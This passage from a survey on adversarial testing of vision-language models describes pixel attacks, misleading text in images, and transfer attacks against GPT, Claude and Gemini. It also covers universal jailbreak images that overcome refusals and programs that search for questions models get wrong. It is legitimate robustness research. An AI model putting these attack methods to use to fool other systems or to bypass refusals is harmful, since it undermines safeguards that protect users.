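Using only the encoder attack would overstate the robustness of deep-fusion models. They resist it five times in six, but the first-token attack succeeds on more than half of the same questions with the same budget. On 24.6% of the questions that deep-fusion models first answered correctly, the first-token attack succeeded where both other pixel attacks failed, compared with 15.2% for projection models.

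A further experiment suggests why the encoder is a poor target in newer models. Zhang and colleagues reran the models on altered pictures from successful whole-answer attacks, replacing the internal state of the early layers with the state that the original picture produces. They tried every possible depth for the replacement. At least one depth restored the right answer in 92.2% of cases for projection models, 62.6% for shallow-fusion models and only 25.6% for deep-fusion models. These results fit the idea that the altered picture affects a deep-fusion model at many points. However, the groups also differ in training data and age, so the comparison can't establish that fusion is the cause.

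### Misleading text in the picture

An evaluator can also add words to the picture and leave its pixels mostly unchanged. FusionAudit includes two tests of this kind. One, the plain overlay, prints a wrong answer over a fixed part of the picture. In one example, a banner stated that the correct answer was "yes". Qwen3.5-2B's attention to the banner was about twice its attention to the same area of the original picture, but the model still correctly answered "no".

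To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues showed each model the picture with the overlay and asked it, in two different prompts, to read the added text and to answer the original question. They compared how often the model could report the text with how often it gave a wrong answer that contained the text.

| Result (% of questions first answered correctly) | Projection | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion |
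|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the overlaid text when asked to read it | 38.9 | 68.6 | 81.0 |
| Adopts the text in a wrong answer | 22.4 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| Any wrong answer, plain overlay | 26.5 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| Any wrong answer, blended text | 15.3 | 34.5 | 28.2 |

Newer models read the overlay far more often and adopt it less often, though the evidence for less adoption is weaker. One old model, BLIP2, gave a wrong answer in 69.4% of cases with the overlay, while the other three projection models averaged only about 12%, slightly less than the deep-fusion group. There are also exceptions among the new models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, which failed on 27.2% of questions with the overlay.

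A model that resists false text in a banner can still fail when the text is presented in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also tested blended text, using an image generator to write the wrong answer into the picture as if it belonged there, for example as a chart annotation or a sign. Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate rose from 4.0% with the banner to 27.8% with blended text.

An image generator could make the test unfair by damaging the evidence for the right answer, so the researchers checked for this. They took 100 edited MME pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B had failed and covered the added text with a black patch. The model then answered correctly on 98 of them. For charts and documents, they used text-recognition software. When the software could find the right answer in the original, it also found it in 92.3% of the edited versions. A manual check of the rest found that the edit had destroyed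 the evidence in 0.85% of the pictures. The choice of generator had a larger effect. Three of the four generators tested led to average failure rates of about 19%, while one backed by Google's Gemini caused more failures, mainly on MME. The average over all 18 models in the main results is about 28%, so those results probably come from the Gemini version.

These checks establish that the right answer is still in the picture, but not that a person would always give it, since a forged annotation on a chart can mislead people too. A failure on blended text therefore shows that a model relies on false evidence. A failure after an invisible pixel change is hard to excuse on the grounds that a person might also have been misled.

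Strictly speaking, both text tests are passive, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the wrong answer in advance and did not revise the picture in response to a model's answer. They adapted only in choosing to try blended text after seeing how models handled the overlay.

### Combining the attacks

No single attack in FusionAudit was the strongest on every model. The first-token attack came first on 16 of the 18. But on Qwen2.5-VL-3B the whole-answer attack succeeded more often, by 66.6% to 59.5%, and on BLIP2 the plain overlay beat every pixel attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted a question as failed if any of the attacks worked on it. If *C* is the model's clean-correct set and *S*ₐ is the part of it on which attack *a* succeeds, the estimated risk is

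$$\hat{R} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_a S_a\right|}{|C|}$$

They first calculated this risk for three tests (the encoder attack, the whole-answer attack and the plain overlay). After studying the weaknesses of those tests, they designed two more, the first-token attack and blended text, and calculated the risk again for all five. The average for the deep-fusion group rose from 50.5% to 75.6%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the risk rose from 44.7% to 78.9%. Of the roughly 1,210 questions this model answered correctly before any attack, the number it failed rose from about 540 to about 955.

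The five attacks overlap only partly in the questions they succeed on. Their separate success rates on Qwen3-VL-4B were 11.8%, 37.4%, 61.1%, 12.6% and 29.9%, and at least one attack worked on 78.9% of the questions. That combined figure would have been about 87% if the attacks had succeeded independently, and 61.1% if the weaker attacks had worked only where the strongest one did. The actual figure is closer to the one for independent attacks, so an evaluator who dropped the weaker attacks would miss many failures.

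A union can only stay the same or grow when an evaluator adds attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 24.2 to 26.0 points for the rise in the deep-fusion group and note that it excludes zero, but that result was almost guaranteed. Two extra attacks designed without any diagnosis would probably have raised the total as well, so the 25-point rise can't all be attributed to diagnosis. The direct comparison between the whole-answer and first-token attacks, at 39.8% and 56.8%, is better evidence for diagnosis because both had the same budget and neither benefits from the union.

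The combined measure also changed the models' ranking. Eight of the 18 moved at least three places from their rank under the whole-answer attack alone, and Gemma3-12B fell from second most robust to seventh. Some of this movement comes from close scores, since the models ranked second to eighth under the whole-answer attack were within 7.4 points of one another. Gemma3-12B led Qwen3.5-9B by only 2.6 points (35.7% against 38.3%), with a standard error of about 2. Under the first-token attack, however, Gemma3-12B failed on 69.5% of questions and Qwen3.5-9B on 39.2%. That 30-point difference is far too large to be chance, and the usual single-attack test did not reveal it.

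Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the first-token results depended on the details of the search, using 300 of the questions.

- Three different random starts gave similar results, with a median standard deviation of 1.3 points.
- Success mostly levelled off after 30 to 40 steps, and going up to 50 steps added between 1.0 and 2.8 points, depending on the group.
- The order of the three groups stayed the same with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

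When a model ran out of memory at a picture's full size, the researchers computed the attack on a smaller copy and enlarged the resulting noise. This may weaken the attack, which could make some models look more robust than they are.

### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

PGD needs gradients, and the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't give outsiders access to them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways around this in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. A query attack sends the model many altered pictures and uses its answers to infer which changes help. Testing each colour value separately would take 150,528 queries for a single step, so practical versions make rougher estimates from fewer queries. A transfer attack builds a picture against other models, called surrogates, whose weights are public, then shows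 it to the closed model without adjusting it based on that model's answers.

The approximation used for PGD also explains when transfer works. A change δ found on the surrogate raises the closed model's loss by roughly δ · ∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the closed model's gradient. The attack therefore works if the two models' gradients point in similar directions, as *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains. A change that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate may have no effect on another model.

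Researchers try to avoid such peculiarities by attacking several surrogates at once. In most recent tests the attacker also picks a second picture, the target, and tries to make the closed model describe that picture instead of the original one. A general form of the search, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use as their starting point, is

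$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\left(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

Here *f*ₘ is surrogate encoder *m*, and *D*ₘ measures the difference between its outputs for the two pictures. A change that brings the outputs closer together in several different encoders is more likely to do the same in an encoder the attacker has never seen. Zhao and colleagues' results support this. With four similar surrogates, their attack made GPT-6 Astra describe the target in 60% of cases. Adding two surrogates of other types raised the rate to 73%.

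### The same model under weak and strong attacks

The simplest demonstration uses ordinary classification. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used three public image classifiers to alter pictures, with a budget of 16/255, and then gave the pictures to closed models. GPT-4o classified 77.1% of the unaltered pictures correctly. After an attack with a 2018 method, it still classified 77.0% correctly, so an evaluator with only that method would have found almost no weakness in GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues' own attack lowered its accuracy to 43.1%. A Gemini Pro model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% under the 2018 method and 61.1% under the new one, and a Claude Sonnet model's fell from 68.3% to 61.0% and 40.0%.

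Weak and strong attacks differ more when the attacker wants a particular wrong description, because a weak attack almost never produces one by accident. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on this task, as did the teams of Jia and Zhao. The main tests all used a budget of 16/255 and a judge model to check whether the description matched the target. The table shows the success rates of the weakest and strongest attacks in each comparison.

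| Tested by | Model | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.1% | 88.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 | 0.2% | 78.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 69.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 82.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.1% | 77.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 73% |
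| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 99% |

The weakest attacks sometimes had fewer surrogates, which explains part of the difference. But in the comparison by Jia and colleagues, one attack scored 0.2% on GPT-5.5 and another scored 69.6%, although they differed only in how they searched and had the same surrogates, limit on pixel changes and number of steps. A low success rate can therefore reflect a poor search even when the stated budget is large. Newer attacks are also not always stronger. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a method published in 2026 reached only 2% on GPT-6 Astra, while a 2023 method reached 11%.

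Testing with a weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order of robustness. Li and colleagues ran a second version of their test, in which an attack succeeded if the resulting description differed enough from the description of the original picture. One weak attack succeeded 42.2% of the time against Claude 3.5, the highest rate among four closed models, and 7.6% of the time against GPT-5. The strongest attack succeeded least often against Claude 3.5 (66.7%) and most often against GPT-5 (99.2%). Some of Claude's failures under the weak attack may be due to the scoring, since two loosely worded descriptions of the same picture can differ enough to count as a success.

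The gaps between models also depend on the attack. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 68.3% of pictures with Claude Opus 5 and 31.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of 37 points. Jia and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 75.6% and 61.4%, a difference of 14 points. So most of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent advantage was specific to the earlier attack.

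Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 8.2% of pictures with Claude 3.5. Jia and colleagues measured a 72.4% success rate for the same attack on Claude Opus 4.8, although they used different target pictures. Reasoning about the picture doesn't seem to help much either. OpenAI's o3, which can reason over images, gave the attacker's description in 98% of Zhao and colleagues' tests, sometimes after detecting suspicious marks in the picture.

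The overall pattern in these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Zhao and colleagues' main results come from 100 pairs of pictures, so a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the choice of pairs can change the rate by more than that. Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on six closed models, first with 100 pairs and then with 1,000. Average success fell from 85.5%, 69.0% and 63.8% with the small sample to 75.0%, 58.9% and 53.7% with the large one, evidently because the small sample contained easier pairs. The rate also depends on how success is defined. The judge counted 60% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions as matching the target, but only 20% contained all the keywords that people had assigned to the target picture. At a budget of 4/255, every transfer attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that were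 hardest to attack.

### Why some image attacks do not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) used more than 40 open VLMs to search for single images that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Gradient-based search always found such an image for the model under attack, usually in fewer than 500 steps. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

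Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images transferred only between closely related models. When they attacked one model and tested three others that had the same starting weights but additional training data, a judge's score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on those three, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Even within a single model, an image made after one pass through the training data had little effect after three passes. Images made against eight models closely related to a target worked almost as well as a direct attack on it, except when the target had gone through a different training procedure. They said that they had not shown transfer attacks to be impossible.

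Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's internal coordinates. An altered input has exactly the same effect on both. A change made directly to the internal state of one network is different, because in the other network it points in an unrelated direction. If the rotation is random and the internal state has *H* dimensions, the ratio *R* of the effect on the second network to the effect on the first has an average size of about

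$$\mathrm{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and the small effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues argue that, in a language model with an image encoder attached, a picture acts much like a change to the model's internal state, while text is its true input. Their experiments fit this view. Text attacks built against two VLMs worked on some of 14 other VLMs, with success rates from 0% to 100%, but image attacks transferred only when the models represented pictures in closely aligned ways.

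This could also explain why later attacks on closed models succeed. Those attacks match what public encoders extract from a picture, and closed models may well use encoders that represent pictures similarly. Li and colleagues found that removing CLIP, a widely used public encoder, from their surrogates reduced success more than removing either of the other types. But the encoders inside GPT, Claude and Gemini are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check directly whether they resemble the public ones.

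The two kinds of attack also have different goals. One aims to change what a model reports seeing, for example by making it describe a dog as a boat. Schaeffer and colleagues sought one picture that would overcome a model's refusals across many requests, which is probably harder to transfer to another model. But their negative result may partly reflect the search methods of the time. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports pictures of this kind that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to searches that fitted the surrogate too closely.

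If a transfer attack fails on a closed model, the model may be robust, or it may just be unlike the surrogates. An evaluator can roughly estimate how much transfer attacks miss by testing a model with both transfer attacks and attacks that use the model's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues did this with a classifier trained to resist attacks. It classified 64% of pictures correctly under transfer attacks, but only 46% when the attacker could use the classifier's gradients.

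## Can a program find ordinary questions that a model gets wrong?

Few users will see an image that an attacker has tuned pixel by pixel. A search can instead leave the picture natural, or nearly so, and look for a fair question that the model answers wrongly. A newly written question has no reference answer, so somebody has to decide whether it makes sense and whether the model got it wrong. Pixel attacks mostly avoid this problem because an altered benchmark picture keeps its reference answer.

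### Inputs that a model treats alike

An early program, MultiMon, got around the missing reference answers. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used what they call erroneous agreement: if two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong. They applied the idea to the half of CLIP that turns text into vectors, which many image generators used to read their prompts. MultiMon works in three steps:

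1. Compare every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. Among the pairs that a second text encoder treats as different, keep the 150 that CLIP encodes most alike, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. Show these pairs to a language model and ask it what general kinds of mistake they have in common.
3. Ask a language model to write new pairs of each kind, and check whether CLIP confuses those too.

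GPT-4 described 14 systematic failures, including ignored negation, quantity words and spatial relations. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. When language models guessed CLIP's weaknesses without seeing the 150 pairs, they named only 2 of the 14 failures, so most of the descriptions came from evidence about CLIP rather than general knowledge.

Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators. At least one of the two pictures was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% when the same procedure started from random sentences. If the errors within a pair were independent, about 55% and 11% of the individual pictures were wrong.

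MultiMon tested systems that generate images rather than models that answer questions about them. It also used feedback only once, since CLIP's results on the new pairs didn't affect which pairs the program wrote next. More recent programs use many rounds of feedback.

### Training a program to ask harder questions

*FuzzingRL* is named after fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many varied inputs until it fails. It uses a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write questions that test the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The pictures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

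Every question tests one of 24 abilities, such as recognizing colours, counting or reading text, and varies the basic question in one of eight ways. The writer can:

- alter the picture slightly, for example by flipping it
- paraphrase the question
- add a negation or another logical twist
- add a plausible but unsupported suggestion
- combine several conditions
- ask about something that defies expectations, such as a hand with six fingers
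- ask about depth or hidden objects
- ask about a hypothetical change, such as how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived.

These variations make questions harder even without any training. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions, the target's accuracy was 93.3% without the variations and 85.3% with them. The share of unanswerable questions fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, so unanswerable questions don't explain the lower accuracy.

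The training first teaches the writer the required format, and then repeats a cycle:

1. For one picture and one ability, the writer produces several questions with different variations.
2. The target answers them.
3. A judge gives each question a score of 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, and −1 if the picture doesn't contain the answer.
4. The program pairs a question with the highest score, *q*⁺, with one that has the lowest, *q*⁻. Both concern the same picture and ability, so they differ mainly in variation and wording.
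5. The program adjusts the writer to make *q*⁺ more likely and *q*⁻ less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. If π is the current writer and π₀ the version before this training, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(q^+)}{\pi_0(q^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(q^-)}{\pi_0(q^-)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly each pair counts. The loss falls as the writer comes to favour *q*⁺ over *q*⁻ more than it did at the start. A second term penalizes it for drifting too far from π₀.

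After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%, making its failure rate about 2.6 times as high. People judged 7.75% of the trained writer's questions unanswerable. Some recurring failures were simple. The target's answer could change when "closer to you" became "closer to the camera", it answered yes too often, and its counts became unreliable above five.

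The researchers also gave questions from the trained writer to other models. GPT-4o answered 83.9% correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash 78.7%, Qwen3-VL-32B 73.8%, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B 69.6% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 67.5%, while people answered all of them correctly. The failures therefore transfer to other models to some extent. But the table has no scores for questions from an untrained writer, so we can't tell how much harder the training made the questions for these models. On three models not used in training, the failure rate peaked at about the fourth round and then levelled off or fell. The researchers therefore stopped at round four, so those three models influenced which version of the writer they kept.

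One of the paper's main comparisons probably names the wrong model. It reports that GPT-4o failed on 34.47% of the trained writer's questions, but GPT-4o's accuracy of 83.9% implies a failure rate of only 16.1%. The 34.47% almost certainly belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy was 65.53%. The same comparison gives a failure rate of 6.7% on questions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a figure the paper elsewhere also attributes to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The trained writer probably did beat the other writers by a wide margin, but on the model it had trained against.

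### Paying for variety

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find questions that another gets wrong. The questioner writes questions about a picture, the model under test (the answerer) replies, and a larger verifier model reasons about the question and the answer before judging both. Only the questioner learns. A valid question must be grammatical, ask about one thing, require the picture to answer and have one clear answer. A questioner rewarded for every failure could keep asking about the same weakness, so the paper designs its reward to prevent this.

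For a question *q*, let *V* = 1 if it is valid and *C* = 1 if the answerer gets it right, with 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

A valid question that the answerer gets right earns nothing, and an invalid one costs λ₂. A valid question that it gets wrong earns more if it is new. The first novelty term compares the question's vector, *e*(*q*), with those of earlier questions *q*′ that the answerer got wrong on the same picture:

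$$\delta_{\text{meaning}} = 1 - \max_{q'} \cos\left(e(q), e(q')\right)$$

The second depends on *n*, the number of questions in a memory for the whole dataset that begin with the same two words:

$$\delta_{\text{wording}} = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Suppose that λ₁ is 1 and the memory already holds 99 questions starting with "How many". Another "How many" question that has a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier failure on the same picture gets a reward of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. A question with a new opening and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, almost 15 times as much. The questioner writes several sets of questions for each picture, and training reinforces the sets with rewards above the group's average.

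Removing both novelty terms raised the failure rate from 47.6% to 66.7%, but the questioner then repeated a few templates. A measure of variety in the questions' opening words fell from 0.53 to 0.16. It was only 0.19 with the meaning term alone, so the wording term kept the questioner from settling on a template. The version without either term had the highest failure rate but was therefore one of the least useful for finding other faults in the model.

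Jain and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones, using 1,000 COCO photographs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and answerer. One was ConMe, an existing prompting method that bases its second round of questions on the model's first answers. The table shows the other three: the untrained questioner, a questioner fine-tuned on existing benchmarks of VLM failures, and expert iteration, which trained the questioner for five rounds on its own successful questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, judged the results. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the number of valid questions answered wrongly per 100 written.

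| Questioner | Valid questions | Failures among valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills tested | Failures per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuned on benchmarks | 83.9% | 37.0% | 0.23 | 99 | 31.0 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 0.19 | 103 | 33.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 | 39.7 |

The paper's conclusion describes the difference between 126 and 109 as "16% more failures", but according to its own table, these are counts of skills. A language model labelled the skills that each valid question requires, and a program grouped the labels. The counts include skills that the answerer handled correctly. The trained questioner tested 16% more skills than the untrained one, but produced 47% more failures per question written (39.7 against 27.0). The skill count also depends on how the program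 groups the labels. Another version of the paper lists 131 skills instead of 126, with the same failure rate.

### Changing the scene

A program can also search for difficult scenes instead of difficult questions. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts from the caption of a photograph. A language model proposes edits to the caption, such as a new background or a second object, and a filter drops captions that sound implausible. An image generator makes a picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector checks that the picture still contains the object that answers the question. The program then keeps the picture on which one VLM, Gemma-4-12B, does worst, and edits its caption again, up to three times. The accuracy of the tested VLMs fell by about 23% on average on the resulting pictures. Because the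 program selects pictures using only Gemma-4-12B's performance, they are a frozen adversarial set for every other model.

The pictures contain no tuned noise and can look natural, but they may show odd scenes that a user would never photograph. One caption ends up describing a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, in front of a pond and surrounded by tiny planets.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, search for combinations of conditions, such as a nearby pedestrian in bad weather, under which a model fails consistently. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so they use two search methods. One extends a small set of promising and varied combinations step by step. The other statistically estimates which combinations are likely to cause failures and tests those, while still trying combinations it is uncertain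 about. In driving scenes, they found models that overlooked major obstructions and gave advice that would have led to a crash in simulation. Such a search produces a description that an engineer can check on new pictures, which is more useful than a single failing example.

### How many of the failures are real?

A search rewards whatever the judge counts as a failure, including correct answers marked wrong because the judge or the reference answer is mistaken. Qi and Wang (2026) measured how common this is in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions from existing annotations of photographs, and Qwen3-VL-8B appeared to fail on 22.2% of the pairs. One author then checked 100 of the apparent failures by hand and found that 45 were clear errors by the model, 37 had a wrong stored answer, and 18 were ambiguous.

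Even a small share of wrong labels can have this effect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have the wrong stored answer, and that the model answers correctly 90% of the time. On the 950 correctly labeled questions, it makes 95 errors. On the other 50, it gives 45 correct answers, which the program records as errors. So 45 of the 140 recorded failures, or 32%, are false, although only 5% of the labels are wrong. This share rises with the model's accuracy. If the model were right 98% of the time, 49 of the 68 recorded failures, or 72%, would be false.

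Qi and Wang had three other models answer each question without seeing the stored answer, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the stored answer. This removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels but also discarded a third of the real errors. The filter may do worse on new pairs, because they calibrated it on the same 100 pairs.

Automatic checks of pictures also make mistakes. Sivakumar and colleagues had people check 699 generated images. Of the images the detector had passed, 79, or about one in six, did not show the required object. The share could be higher in the finished test, because the search keeps the pictures that are hardest for Gemma-4-12B, and a model is unlikely to name an object that isn't in the picture.

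FuzzingRL uses GPT-4o as its first judge, asking it five times about each answer. The program accepts the result if at least 80% of the verdicts agree and GPT-4o reports high confidence each time. Otherwise a person decides. GPT-4o agreed with people in 88% of the high-confidence cases and 61% of the low-confidence ones. Since people decide the low-confidence cases, the errors that go straight into the training come from the 12% of high-confidence cases where GPT-4o and people disagreed. At the start, the target model answered about 134 of every 1,000 questions wrongly. If the judge misread 12% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, it would report about 118 of the real failures and add about 104 false ones, so nearly half of the rewarded questions would not be failures. The final accuracy figures are more reliable because people marked those answers.

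Jain and colleagues used Gemini's verdicts to calculate their failure rates. Crowd workers agreed with Gemini on 80% of its decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of those about whether the answer was wrong. The table shows how the 25% disagreement about answers could change the failure rate, assuming that the crowd workers were right and that the disagreement applies equally to both questioners.

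| Assumption about Gemini's errors | Trained questioner | Untrained questioner |
|---|---|---|
| No errors (as reported) | 47.6% | 32.2% |
| Misjudges 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Only marks right answers as wrong | 22.6% | 7.2% |
| Only marks wrong answers as right | 72.6% | 57.2% |

The true failure rate for the trained questioner could thus be anywhere from 23% to 73%. Its lead over the untrained one is more certain, since it appears in every row of the table. The lead could still be exaggerated if Gemini marks correct answers wrong more often on the trained questioner's questions. That is plausible, because the training rewarded questions on which the verifier marked the answer wrong, even if the answer was correct. Evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training helps only if the two make different mistakes.

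### Why accuracy on generated questions is not accuracy in use

The search picked questions that Qwen2.5-VL-32B tends to get wrong, so an accuracy of 65.53% after four rounds does not mean that users get a wrong answer a third of the time. The weighting that Uesato and colleagues used to recover a real failure rate won't work here, because nobody knows how likely users are to ask each generated question, and a trained question generator would almost never produce many of the questions that people do ask.

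Even a valid question may be one that few people would ask. Jain and colleagues quote an answerable question that asks for the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it.

Qwen3-VL-8B's measured performance depends heavily on how the test questions are found. Jain and colleagues tested it with four trained questioners, and it failed 23.7%, 26.8%, 29.4% or 39.0% of the valid questions, depending on the questioner's size and training method. Qi and Wang tested it on pairs of questions that it had failed before, after filtering out bad labels, and it got 10.0% of the pairs right. It got 87.4% right on pairs that they drew without regard to its answers and that a person labelled. Both of Qi and Wang's figures can be accurate, but only the second measures performance on questions that weren't selected based on the model's errors. Even those questions were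 generated rather than taken from real users' requests.

The ranking of two models can also change with the size of the questioner. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed slightly more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a 3-billion-parameter questioner (47.6% against 44.6%), but slightly less often with a 7-billion-parameter one (51.3% against 54.3%). These differences are small enough that chance may explain them, and they give no reason to prefer either model.

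Generated questions are better evidence about where a model is weak. With the smaller questioner, failure rates for recognizing signs were at least 49% for all three answerers. Failure rates for detecting fine-grained differences ranged from 58% for the weakest model to 12% for the strongest. A developer could follow up on such a pattern with questions collected another way.

### Mining old questions and searching for new ones

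In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) combined passive testing with a search while developing a 460-million-parameter VLM for phones. In the passive part, which they call mining, the model answered every question in a pool of labelled training data, and they kept clear errors for which the reference answer seemed reliable. Mining finds failures with trusted reference answers, but only on questions that somebody has already written.

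For the active part, a larger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, acted as a teacher. It began with a catalogue of 13 suspected weaknesses written by the researchers. In each round, it received 21 pictures and wrote up to four questions about each, aimed at weaknesses in the catalogue. For every question, it also had to describe a person who might plausibly ask it. The small model answered the questions, and the teacher graded the answers and rewrote the catalogue at the end of the round based on the latest failures.

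The pictures came from 52 data sources. The program chose source *s* with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{\varepsilon}{|S|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{r}_s$$

where |*S*| is the number of sources, *r̂*ₛ is the failure rate on source *s* so far, and ε = 0.35 is the share meant for exploration. The first term gives every source some chance, and the second favours sources on which the model has been failing. With four sources, the first term is 0.35/4 = 0.0875. A source with a failure rate of 80% then has a weight of 0.0875 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.6075. The table does the same for the other three and divides each weight by their sum, 1.39. Its last column first rescales the failure rates so that they add up to 1.

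| Source | Failure rate so far | Weight | Chance, formula as printed | Chance, rates rescaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 80% | 0.6075 | 43.7% | 41.3% |
| Documents | 50% | 0.4125 | 29.7% | 29.1% |
| Street scenes | 20% | 0.2175 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Animals | 10% | 0.1525 | 11.0% | 12.8% |

The two readings of the formula give similar results in this invented example, but they would not with 52 sources. If the failure rate averaged about 70%, the first terms would add up to 0.35 and the second terms to about 24, so exploration would get between 1% and 2% of the choices instead of 35%. A source that seemed easy early on would then get very little further testing. The printed formula doesn't show which version the program used.

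Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% of them wrong or partly wrong. Hashmi and colleagues write that uniform sampling would have given a very different result, but they report no such comparison, so it is unknown how much the search contributed to that figure. The teacher also wrote the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the catalogue can't include failures the teacher doesn't notice.

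The clearest evidence of discovery is the catalogue, where the teacher added 24 weaknesses to the original 13. Eight of the 24 fell into seven categories that the researchers' list did not cover. For example, the small model invented mistakes when asked to find errors in a text, and produced gibberish in response to simple arithmetic. All 24 had appeared by round 51, and the next 10,872 graded answers added no more. The search may have found most of what this teacher could find with these pictures, but the model could still have other weaknesses, particularly as the teacher had to fit every failure into a fixed list of 19 categories.

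Hashmi and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis was useful for training. They trained several versions of the small model on material aimed at the weaknesses they had found, and others on the same amount of random material. The average score on document benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 72.5 with the best targeted version and fell to 70.3 with the best random one. The targeted material hardly changed scores in the other three areas. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the targeted material, much of which the teacher had written and checked. But the benchmarks are independent of the teacher's questions, so the improvement is some evidence that the mining and the search had found real weaknesses.

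## Is a test made from one model's failures fair to other models?

Researchers often turn one model's failures into a fixed adversarial test set because searching for new failures in every model takes more work. Comparing other models on this set is fair only if its questions are hard for models in general.

AdVQA, the set that includes the question about the cat's tie, allows a direct check. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) built it from the failures of MoViE+MCAN, the 2020 winner of a yearly question-answering contest. All the models tested are now obsolete, but the results still matter because they include a second copy of MoViE+MCAN that the question writers never saw.

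### How people collected the failures

The work had three phases:

1. **Questioning.** A paid worker saw a photograph, typed a question and immediately got the model's answer. She kept trying until she found a question that the model got wrong, and could stop after ten attempts. She earned a bonus if other workers confirmed the failure.
2. **Validation.** Two other workers judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements.
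3. **Answering.** Ten people answered each remaining question, with the option of marking it unanswerable.

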